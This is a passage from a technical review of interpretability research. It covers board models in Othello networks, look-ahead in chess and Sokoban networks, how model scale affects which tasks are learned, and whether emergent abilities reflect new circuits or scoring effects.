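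Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. The error rate rose to 2.8–6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard also found that a simple transformation could align the internal features of different models, with similarity scores of 73–97% on random games. They consider this alignment stronger evidence for a board model than the earlier probes.

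The alignment result is less convincing than the error rates. The models compared were trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal predictions 24–38% of the time on random games. Models that predict the same moves could also develop similar final-layer features without representing the board accurately. The result does not show whether general or local rules compute those features.

Othello networks seem to form a board model partly because it is useful for predicting later moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a "myopic" Othello network, in which training adjusts the computation at each move only to improve the prediction made there, not later ones. This network represented the board much less accurately than an ordinary one and never performed as well.

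### Looking ahead in chess

Predicting a legal Othello move requires only the current position, but a good chess move often depends on what will follow. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that proposes moves, without the search program. This network is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each square as a token and chooses a move in one forward pass.

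The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a Black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

To test this, they made a small change to each position that altered the network's preferred move but barely affected the weaker version. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the remaining squares, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move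 lands, lowered them by only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

One attention head in layer 12 carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A simple probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

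Jenner and colleagues found good evidence that the network uses likely future moves to choose its next one. They followed only the best line of play, as far as the third move, so their results are not evidence of a full search, which would compare several lines. They also used only positions selected because they seemed to require calculation.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The signal from the seventh move was weak, and Cruz concludes that this move is near the network's limit. In puzzles with two equally good first moves, disrupting the continuation of one often made the network favour the other, so the network takes account of more than one line.

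The mechanism is partly general. The head in layer 12 responds to similar patterns of squares whether they involve moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. But the head matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved, and much less in other puzzles. Some heads are also more active when the line ends in checkmate, and others when it doesn't. Cruz could not determine whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

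#### When heuristics override look-ahead

Other influences on the network's choice of move can also work against look-ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

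The network still showed signs of look-ahead. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. However, 87% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers changed the activations so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, a similar change led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had previously solved.

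Leela's network learns to predict the moves that its search program examines most, and on the forgotten puzzles the search program favoured the correct move 99.4% of the time, so the training objective doesn't explain these errors. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that a preference for safe play works well in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which White could checkmate immediately, but a newer Leela network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced this to excessive weight on defence around one of White's pawns. They also found that the computations for different candidate moves ran largely in parallel, whereas a conventional search program would stop once it had tested the checkmating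 move.

Look-ahead has not replaced heuristics in Leela. The complete engine still relies on a separate search program, which solves forgotten puzzles if it has enough time.

### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Because the player can't pull a box, one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with only 1.29 million parameters. The network runs three layers three times at each step and carries its internal state forward to the next. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and finishing the level and a small penalty for every step.

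A linear probe could predict which way boxes would move up to 50 steps in advance, with over 90% accuracy. When the researchers edited the activations to indicate a different direction, the box moved that way 49% of the time on average. Edits seemed less likely to work if they would get a box stuck. When the researchers tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

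Extra computation improves these plans. Making the network wait for six steps before its first move let it solve 4.7% more levels, and the gains were largest on levels with long solutions. During the wait, the plan in its activations became longer and more accurate. The network also learned to walk in circles before pushing a box, which gave it extra time to compute. Its plan changed 60% faster during these cycles than at other times.

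The benefit of waiting appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. After that, it kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve those without extra time.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish between having a plan and searching among several. They found no sign that the network assigns values to competing plans, and the benefit of waiting didn't depend on how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network instead improves one plan step by step. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) supports the idea that the network stores a plan directly. It reports that many of the network's channels represent a tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later.

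The method also works on levels larger than the 10 × 10 ones used in training. The network's final stage accepts only that size, so the researchers replaced it with their probes. The rest of the network could then solve much larger levels, including one of 13 × 17. Rules tied to particular squares would not transfer in this way.

### Accurate predictions without a map or a law

A network can predict well without learning a model like Othello-GPT's model of the board. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. The networks almost always gave legal directions, but the street map implied by their answers contained streets that don't exist. Networks trained on efficient routes often failed to reach the destination when forced to take detours, while those trained on random walks through the city did much better.

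In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict simulated planetary orbits, which it did accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force acting on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's law of gravitation should have done this easily. Instead, its predictions fitted a law that made no physical sense, and the law changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems.

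### What separates the cases

These networks differ most clearly in whether their tasks require planning. Othello-GPT didn't need to look ahead, because a move's legality doesn't depend on later moves. In chess and Sokoban, the best move often depends on the moves that follow it.

A network can learn to look ahead without being rewarded for winning if it is trained to predict the moves a search program chooses. Leela's network learned this way, whereas the Sokoban network learned from rewards. How rewards affect language models is a separate question, because those models can also write out their steps.

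The network's design probably matters more. The Sokoban network applies the same weights to every part of the board, so a rule learned in one corner works everywhere, and repeated passes let it extend a plan. Othello-GPT has to learn the rule for A4 separately from the equivalent rule for other squares. But Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan in a non-recurrent network trained on Sokoban, so a network can have a plan without repeated passes.

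The variety of the training data may matter too. Efficient taxi routes are a small fraction of the possible routes through a city, and a network can predict them without knowing how the streets off those routes connect. Random walks and random Othello games cover many more situations, which makes rules of thumb less reliable.

These networks differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference is decisive. Researchers could isolate the effect of design by training two transformers on the same Othello games, one with ordinary layers and one that repeats a shared block enough times to carry the board state from each move to the next. If only the repeating network learned an update rule that worked across the whole board, Othello-GPT's local rules would reflect the limits of its design. If both learned local rules, that would be evidence that training favours heuristics even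 when the design allows a general procedure.

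## What larger models learn that smaller ones do not

Larger language models can do tasks that smaller ones can't, but this doesn't show what the extra parameters change. A larger model might replace many special cases with a general procedure, or it might learn more skills of the same kind. There are arguments from capacity for both possibilities.

### Room to memorize and room to generalize

A network that can't store all its training examples has to find regularities in them, so limited capacity should push a small network harder toward a general solution. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that models in the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. When they trained models on larger and larger datasets, the models memorized until they reached capacity, then stored less about individual examples and began to generalize.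 Larger models have more room for special cases, and *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that they can memorize more random answers. Larger models also memorize faster.

The opposite argument is that a general circuit needs spare capacity while it forms. In networks trained on modular addition, the circuit developed for thousands of epochs before test loss fell. A small network may have no weights to spare for a circuit that takes so long to become useful, while a large one can hold both memorized answers and the unfinished circuit.

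At 3.6 bits per parameter, however, even a language model with 4.7 billion parameters could store only about 17 billion bits, or 0.08 bits for each token of a 210-billion-token text. Models of every size therefore have to compress the text, and the important question is which parts of it get the limited capacity.

### Which features a network keeps

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft et al., 2026) starts from the usual scaling formula, in which one part of the loss depends on the number of parameters and another on the amount of data. Unlimited data removes only the second part. If the formula still holds with unlimited data, which the paper notes it may not, a small enough model never reaches a larger model's loss, however long it trains, so there must be something in the data that it never learns.

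To find out what larger models learn that smaller ones do not, the researchers studied a simplified network that learns a mixture of tasks. The network compresses each input into N numbers, where N is its width, and uses a separate output to compute each task's answer from them. Each task depends on several features of the input, and a feature's strength is how much it affects the answer. The researchers proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest *utility*, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength.

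Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the examples and a rare one 10%, and each has three features with strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Feature | Frequency × strength | Utility | Smallest width that keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common task, first | 0.9 × 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Common task, second | 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Rare task, first | 0.1 × 1 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Common task, third | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.09 | 4 |
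| Rare task, second | 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Rare task, third | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.01 | 6 |

A network of width 2 learns nothing about the rare task. At width 3, the loss on that task falls from 1.6 to 0.6, which is the combined strength of the two features the network still hasn't learned. A network of width 3 could learn the rare task completely if it trained on nothing else. It doesn't when trained on the mixture, because using the capacity for the common task lowers the average loss more.

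Networks trained on 32 such tasks closely followed the predicted order. Extending training from 100,000 steps to a million did not help networks learn tasks they lacked the capacity for. When tasks also differed in complexity, frequency alone no longer predicted the order, because a complex task's signal is spread over many weak features.

This resembles the quantization model's ordered list of skills. But the theory can't be used to distinguish accumulation from consolidation, because it assumes that no two tasks share a feature. Under that assumption, a larger network can only add to the list.

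### Why rare tasks survive in wide networks

The ranking describes the best possible network, but training also has to find it, even when a rare task appears only occasionally. Huang and colleagues proved that common tasks change the shared layer only through the part of their signal that the network hasn't yet captured. Their combined gradient is at most

2 × √(λδ),

where δ is the uncaptured signal, weighted by frequency, and λ is the highest utility among the common tasks' features. As a wide network learns the common tasks, δ approaches zero and so does their pull on the weights.

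In a narrow network, the tasks compete for capacity. At width 2 in the example, an update towards the rare task's first feature (utility 0.10) displaces part of the common task's second feature (utility 0.45). This raises the loss on the common task, and training on the next examples of that task reverses the update. At width 3, the rare feature can stay because the only common feature competing for the last place has a lower utility (0.09).

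With a single neuron, a fraction of about e^(−2ηG) of a small rare-task update survives until the next one, where η is the learning rate and G is the number of common-task updates in between. For η = 0.01, about 14% survives 100 common-task updates and less than 0.01% survives 500.

The researchers tested this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presenting all the missed examples in one batch, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks retained enough for later batches to add to what they had learned.

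### Invented tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues trained OLMo language models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in examples of two invented tasks, each using 100 arbitrary words with hidden values from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these words were followed by a third word that showed whether the first had the lower value. In the addition task, the third word was the one whose value equalled the sum of the first two values, modulo 100. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, half for training and half for testing. The frequency of task examples in the training data ranged from roughly a thousand per batch to one every ten batches.

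Only the larger models learned the rare versions, and they also answered unseen pairs correctly. On the addition task, only larger models that saw frequent examples grokked.

The effect of model size depended on how often comparison examples appeared in training. With 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of all sizes improved on the task at about the same rate relative to their general progress in predicting text, so larger models only reached the same performance sooner. With one example per batch, the smaller models fell behind one by one and levelled off at different losses. Presenting 100 examples every 100 batches gave worse results than presenting one in every batch, although the total was the same.

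All versions of a task used the same 5,000 training pairs. The efficiency account of grokking depends on the number of distinct examples, so it doesn't explain why the same pairs led to generalization in a large model but not in a small one. But the account compares two ways of fitting the training data, and the small models couldn't fit the rarest versions at all.

The evidence for reduced interference is less complete. The researchers measured whether gradients from ordinary text pointed in the direction that would improve the comparison task, on a scale where 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.10 for the 20-million-parameter model, with large swings between batches, and almost exactly 0 for the 1-billion-parameter model. Unrelated directions are usually closer to perpendicular in larger networks, so some of this difference would arise from size alone. The measure also does not account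 for gradient strength, which the theorem predicts will decrease.

#### Whether the learned procedures are general

There is good evidence of a general procedure for the comparison task. In a model that had learned the task, one direction in the first layer placed the 100 words in order. When the researchers changed a word's position along this direction, the model gave the answer for the new value 96% of the time. The model therefore used a single scale to compare all the pairs, rather than the many separate rules that a bag of heuristics would have needed.

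For addition, larger models represented more of the frequencies that the trigonometric circuit uses. The researchers counted these frequencies but did not intervene on them, so their role in producing the answers is less certain.

Huang and colleagues suggest that memorization helps such procedures form, because a large model retains traces of individual rare examples until it has enough of them to extract the rule. If so, the capacity to store special cases, which seemed to favour heuristics, may allow a general circuit to develop.

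The experiment is strong evidence that larger models learn rare tasks that smaller ones do not, and some evidence that they can learn a general solution to a rare task. But the researchers chose tasks that have a simple rule, which many rare skills in ordinary text may lack. The study also didn't test whether a larger model uses a different mechanism for a task that a smaller one already does well.

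### The same task in models of different sizes

Evidence that heuristics consolidate as models get larger would have to come from comparing models of different sizes that do the same tasks equally well. If consolidation occurs, the larger model should use fewer mechanisms for those tasks, or reuse each mechanism more widely. If the models differ in what they can do, the larger one could appear less consolidated just because it does more.

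*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compares circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spanning 300 billion tokens of training. The task it examines in most detail is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a final group copies "Mary" or lowers the score of "John".

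The heads in these roles changed during training, but the three steps remained. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, when other heads took over. By the researchers' measures, the final group of heads accounted for more than 70% of the relevant effect, and that share did not change sharply when individual heads swapped roles. Larger models used much the same steps, although the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the others used to detect repetition.

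An algorithm can therefore persist while the components that run it change, so a change in components isn't by itself evidence of consolidation. The tasks were also easy enough for small models to do well, so larger models may have had no heuristics left to replace. Tigges and colleagues warn that the pattern could differ on harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution.

Their circuits did grow with model size, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task, but larger models also have more components to include. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) counted how many attention heads had to be removed to do 80% of the possible damage to a model's ability to continue repeated sequences. The number rose from 22 in Pythia-1.4B to 28 in Pythia-6.9B but fell from 5.7% to 2.7% of all heads, so whether the circuit became more spread out depends on which measure we use.

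In three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, removing two to six heads was enough. Venkatesh attributes this to a design in which several heads share part of their computation, so removing one shared part disables them all. The two families also differ in training data, and a circuit with fewer separable parts doesn't necessarily run a more general algorithm.

#### Predicting a large model's circuit from a small one

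If models of different sizes work alike, a small model's circuit should help locate the corresponding circuit in a larger model. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) score how important each attention head and MLP is in the small model, then learn a mapping that converts these scores into scores for the larger model. They then measure the predicted circuit's faithfulness.

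Between Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the method worked about as well as analysing the larger model directly, even on tasks not used to learn the mapping. It worked less well across larger size gaps and in another model family. These are the best results on a multiple-choice task, where higher scores mean that smaller circuits preserve more of the model's behaviour.

| Models | Random mapping | Learned mapping | Direct analysis |
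|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 |

Shao and colleagues describe the last two rows as recoveries of 50% and 28%, but the learned mapping closes only 34% and 6% of the gap when measured from the random baseline. A good prediction shows that the important parts of the two models correspond, but not which algorithm those parts run. A poor prediction could mean that the models use different mechanisms, or only that the mapping failed to match their parts.

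### Counting shared mechanisms

Studies of consolidation also need a reliable way to tell when two examples use the same mechanism. Li and Subramani found that the measured overlap depends heavily on the size of the components being compared. They extracted a circuit for each example of a task and measured how much of it recurred in at least half of the examples. The median was 88.6% when the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were individual neurons. The choice of component size could therefore make almost any model look either consolidated or like a collection of special cases.

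As a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model was pretrained, its reuse of circuit parts across examples peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, whereas consolidation would suggest an increase. However, the model's accuracy stayed near chance for most of training, so the circuits may not have been doing the tasks yet.

A better approach is to test whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ran this test within individual models and found some pairs of versions where neither version's circuit worked on the other version, though none in arithmetic. Repeating the test on models of different sizes trained on the same data could show whether heuristics consolidate with size. If they do, versions that need separate circuits in a small model would share one in a larger model that performs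 equally well.

The closest existing evidence concerns how models handle different languages. When Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active, and later features produced the word in the right language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. We would expect this if larger models tend to use common mechanisms rather than separate ones for each language. But Anthropic compared it with only one smaller model, and the comparison doesn't show whether the two were equally good at the languages tested.

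### Does scale restructure reasoning?

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) claims that scale reorganizes reasoning in some fields but not others. The study compared Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on law, science, code and mathematics. For law, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the models' activations fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger, but for mathematics it stayed at 501.

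These activations come from the final layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. They show how the model represents a set of questions, not the steps it takes to answer them. The legal task was to sort US Supreme Court opinions into 14 subject areas. A model that separates the areas more cleanly could need fewer dimensions without reasoning differently about law.

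The comparison between fields is also unreliable. The code dataset had only 164 problems, and 164 points can't vary in more than 163 dimensions, so code was bound to look simpler than mathematics, which had 7,473 problems. Law in the smaller model and mathematics in both models came out at exactly 501 dimensions, which suggests that the calculation had a ceiling that could have hidden a large change in mathematics. Anderson acknowledges that the datasets differed, that comparing two model sizes can't show whether a change is sudden, and that the study included no interventions. A drop in dimensions would be evidence of consolidation only if interventions also showed that one mechanism in the larger model did the work of several in the smaller one.

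## Emergent abilities: new circuits or effects of measurement

Some abilities, called *emergent abilities*, seem to be missing from small language models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. A sudden gain could mean that a new circuit has formed in the larger models, perhaps one that replaces many special-case heuristics. It could also come from the way researchers score the answers, in which case it isn't evidence that the mechanism changed.

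Discussions of emergence often mix up three comparisons: between models of different sizes, between checkpoints of one training run, and between models of the same size trained from different random seeds. A jump in one doesn't imply a jump in the others. For example, an ability could appear suddenly within individual training runs but become more common only gradually as models grow.

### Abilities that appear with scale

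*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so it could not have been predicted by extending the trend from smaller models. The paper collects examples from five families of language models. On a test of short addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models until 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

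Some techniques also helped only large models. Prompting a model to write a chain of thought worked better than asking for the answer directly only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more.

Wei and colleagues thought the thresholds could change. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

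### How scoring can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that most of these jumps come from strict scoring. Under *exact match*, an answer earns a point only if every token is right. Stanford's institute for AI research, HAI, explains that a sum with one wrong digit therefore scores the same as one that is wildly wrong.

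Suppose that an answer has L tokens and that a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its exact-match score is p^L, and it makes L × (1 − p) errors per answer on average. These are the results for ten tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score | Average errors per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

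On ten-token answers, raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% removes an average of three out of five errors per answer but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 80% to 95% removes half as many errors and adds 49 points. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with 50% per-token accuracy has a 91% chance of getting no answers right on a 100-question test, so the test can miss a weak ability.

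Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to appear suddenly. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. With a larger set of test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match.

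Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities identified there appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and none otherwise. For the LaMDA models, jumps under the multiple-choice grade disappeared under the *Brier score*, which measures how far the probabilities are from the correct answer. They also created apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

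The 92% figure describes where researchers reported jumps, not how many of those jumps vanish under a smoother metric. Schaeffer and colleagues could not check this for most of the model families, whose outputs they lacked. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. They considered scoring an incomplete explanation for the jumps, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. The LaMDA result partly addresses this point, since it shows that scoring can produce a jump on multiple-choice questions too.

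However, a smooth score doesn't show that the mechanism changed gradually. Suppose each of the ten tokens needs its own circuit, the model always gets a token wrong until its circuit forms, and the circuits form one at a time. The number of errors then falls steadily from ten to zero, even though every improvement comes from a new circuit. The exact-match score stays at zero until the tenth circuit forms and then jumps to 100%, although that circuit is no more important than the other nine. The parity experiments with the quantization model gave a similar result, in which networks learned subtasks suddenly but the average changed smoothly.

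### Thresholds in the pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps in performance that remained under smoother metrics. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, performance improved from the start as the pretraining loss fell. On the other four, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems.

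For MMLU and C-Eval, the researchers also measured the probability of the correct option, which likewise began to rise only at about that loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the value a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. The models were therefore becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right. They did not report the same check for the word problems, so strict scoring could explain that threshold, since a model has to get several written steps right.

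On these tests, models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. A small model trained for longer could match a larger one trained for less time, so the threshold depends on the loss a model has reached rather than on its number of parameters. Equal scores don't show that two models use the same mechanism, though, and Du and colleagues did not examine the models' internals. The threshold of 2.2 is also specific to this setup, because loss depends on the training text and how it is tokenized.

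### Induction heads

The best-understood jump within a training run is the formation of *induction heads*, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use the opening of a Harry Potter novel as an example. A model reads the name "Dursley" as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", or "leys" in the plural. When it meets a second "D", it can predict "urs" in three steps:

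1. In an earlier layer, one head has copied information about each token to the position after it. The position of the first "urs" therefore contains the information that "D" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head searches for a position that followed a "D", and finds the first "urs".
3. The head copies "urs" from there and raises its score as the next token.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training, so it isn't a table of common phrases. It normally needs at least two layers, because the induction head uses what the earlier head has copied.

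Olsson and colleagues measured *in-context learning*, the use of earlier text to improve later predictions, as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). On average, the model had given the correct token at most 16% more probability at the 500th position than at the 50th, and this rose to about 50% more. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss curve had a visible bump.

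Strict scoring can't explain this jump, because the loss is a smooth metric. The jump happened early in training in models of many sizes, rather than as models got larger, and these models ended with about the same amount of in-context learning. The exception was single-layer models, which never formed induction heads and never learned much from context.

To test the connection, the researchers changed the attention mechanism so that a head could find a position by the preceding token as well as by the token at that position. An induction head normally needs a head in an earlier layer to supply the preceding token, so this change let induction heads form in a single layer. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than they had without the change. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context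 learning. The evidence for large models is only correlational, because the researchers removed no heads from them. They also had about 15 checkpoints for each large model, and they note that induction heads and better in-context learning could both result from a more general ability to combine layers.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) supports the causal account in a small transformer whose training can be described by 19 quantities. Three of these grew larger than the others and together make up an induction head. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the head still formed, slightly sooner than with all 19.

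*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) argues that debates about metrics and loss thresholds miss the nature of emergence, which it defines as an ability arising from the cooperation of many simple parts and not reducible to what each part does. Copying does require two attention heads to cooperate, but researchers who know what each head does can work out what the pair will do. At least some sudden abilities can therefore be explained by their parts.

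### Grammar in BERT

Sudden changes also occur in how a model handles grammar. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, from three random starts. They measured how often its attention heads connected grammatically related words, such as a noun and its adjective.

This *syntactic attention* appeared abruptly in every run, together with a steep drop in loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Later in the same drop, the model suddenly became better at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones. Both changes were still abrupt when measured with smooth metrics.

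The researchers then penalized attention between grammatically related words throughout training. Syntactic attention did not develop, and neither did the more complex grammatical abilities. This is better evidence than timing alone that these abilities depend on the attention pattern, although the penalty could also have blocked other useful information passing between the same words.

### Breakthroughs hidden in the average loss

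After the early bump, a language model's loss curve is usually smooth. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that this smooth curve hides many sudden changes. They estimate how much the weights' movement in each direction changes the loss on each example. To a first approximation, this is the slope of the loss in that direction multiplied by the distance moved. They then group examples whose losses change at the same time because of movement in the same direction.

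They tried this on a three-layer transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping output digits by their ordinary loss curves separated the columns, but at most about 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry. Their method produced a group in which 97% did. In over a third of the method's groups, the sudden change came after the average loss had flattened.

One of the two leading directions also produced a group that consisted mostly of carries and included every column that can receive one. We would expect this if the network learned a single carry step and used it throughout the sum, as column addition does. But the network could also produce this pattern by learning separate rules for each column at about the same time, and the researchers did not remove or edit the direction to distinguish the two explanations. The 97% is also the best result among many groups.

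In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups of similar grammatical constructions, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Both models were small because the method requires a lot of computation and frequent checkpoints.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a transition in an even smaller model, a character-level model with 3.6 million parameters. At one point in training on Shakespeare, its output changed from fragments to recognizable words, with no unusual change in the loss curve. This is weaker evidence of a new mechanism because the study did not examine the model's circuits, and part of the jump could be an effect of scoring. As with exact match, a word counts as correct only if every letter is right.

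### Jumps between random seeds

Most comparisons across sizes use one model of each size, so it is hard to distinguish the effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote the answer from the last digit to the first and received hints about which digits belonged together, which made the task easier.

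At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some models doing well on the longer numbers and others failing. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but this can look like a jump if, to use invented numbers, successful models score 90% and failed ones 5%.

| Share of models that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 45% | 43% | 5% |
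| 60% | 56% | 90% |

The most common score jumps between the last two rows, although the chance of success rises only from 45% to 60%. A researcher who trains one model at each of these sizes has a 33% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, which is the most likely of the four outcomes. Zhao and colleagues found two clusters under a smooth metric too, so the difference between the models was not an artifact of the metric.

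The models did need a minimum size. One-layer models never succeeded on the longer numbers, though they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on. The smallest successful models had three layers, and most seeds succeeded only with many more. An ability can therefore become possible at one size but typical only at a much larger one.

Testing on longer inputs is also one way to tell a general algorithm from a bag of heuristics. In this experiment, two models of the same size, trained on the same kind of data, could learn methods that worked up to different lengths. Whether a network of a given size finds the more general method may therefore be a matter of probability. But 40 digits is only five more than the longest training examples, so the successful models had not necessarily learned a method that works at any length.

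Zhao and colleagues also studied Qwen2.5, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer 80 times, each time with different random values, and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, some models scored near 0% on MMLU and others 25% or more. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the gap was mainly due to whether a model had learned to answer in the required format. Learning the format is a real and sudden change, but it has little to do with knowledge of the subjects.

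*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) links differences between seeds to changes inside the network. The study used ten training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all the models with 160 or 410 million parameters did. Models learned it at different times in different runs, but larger models learned it earlier on average.

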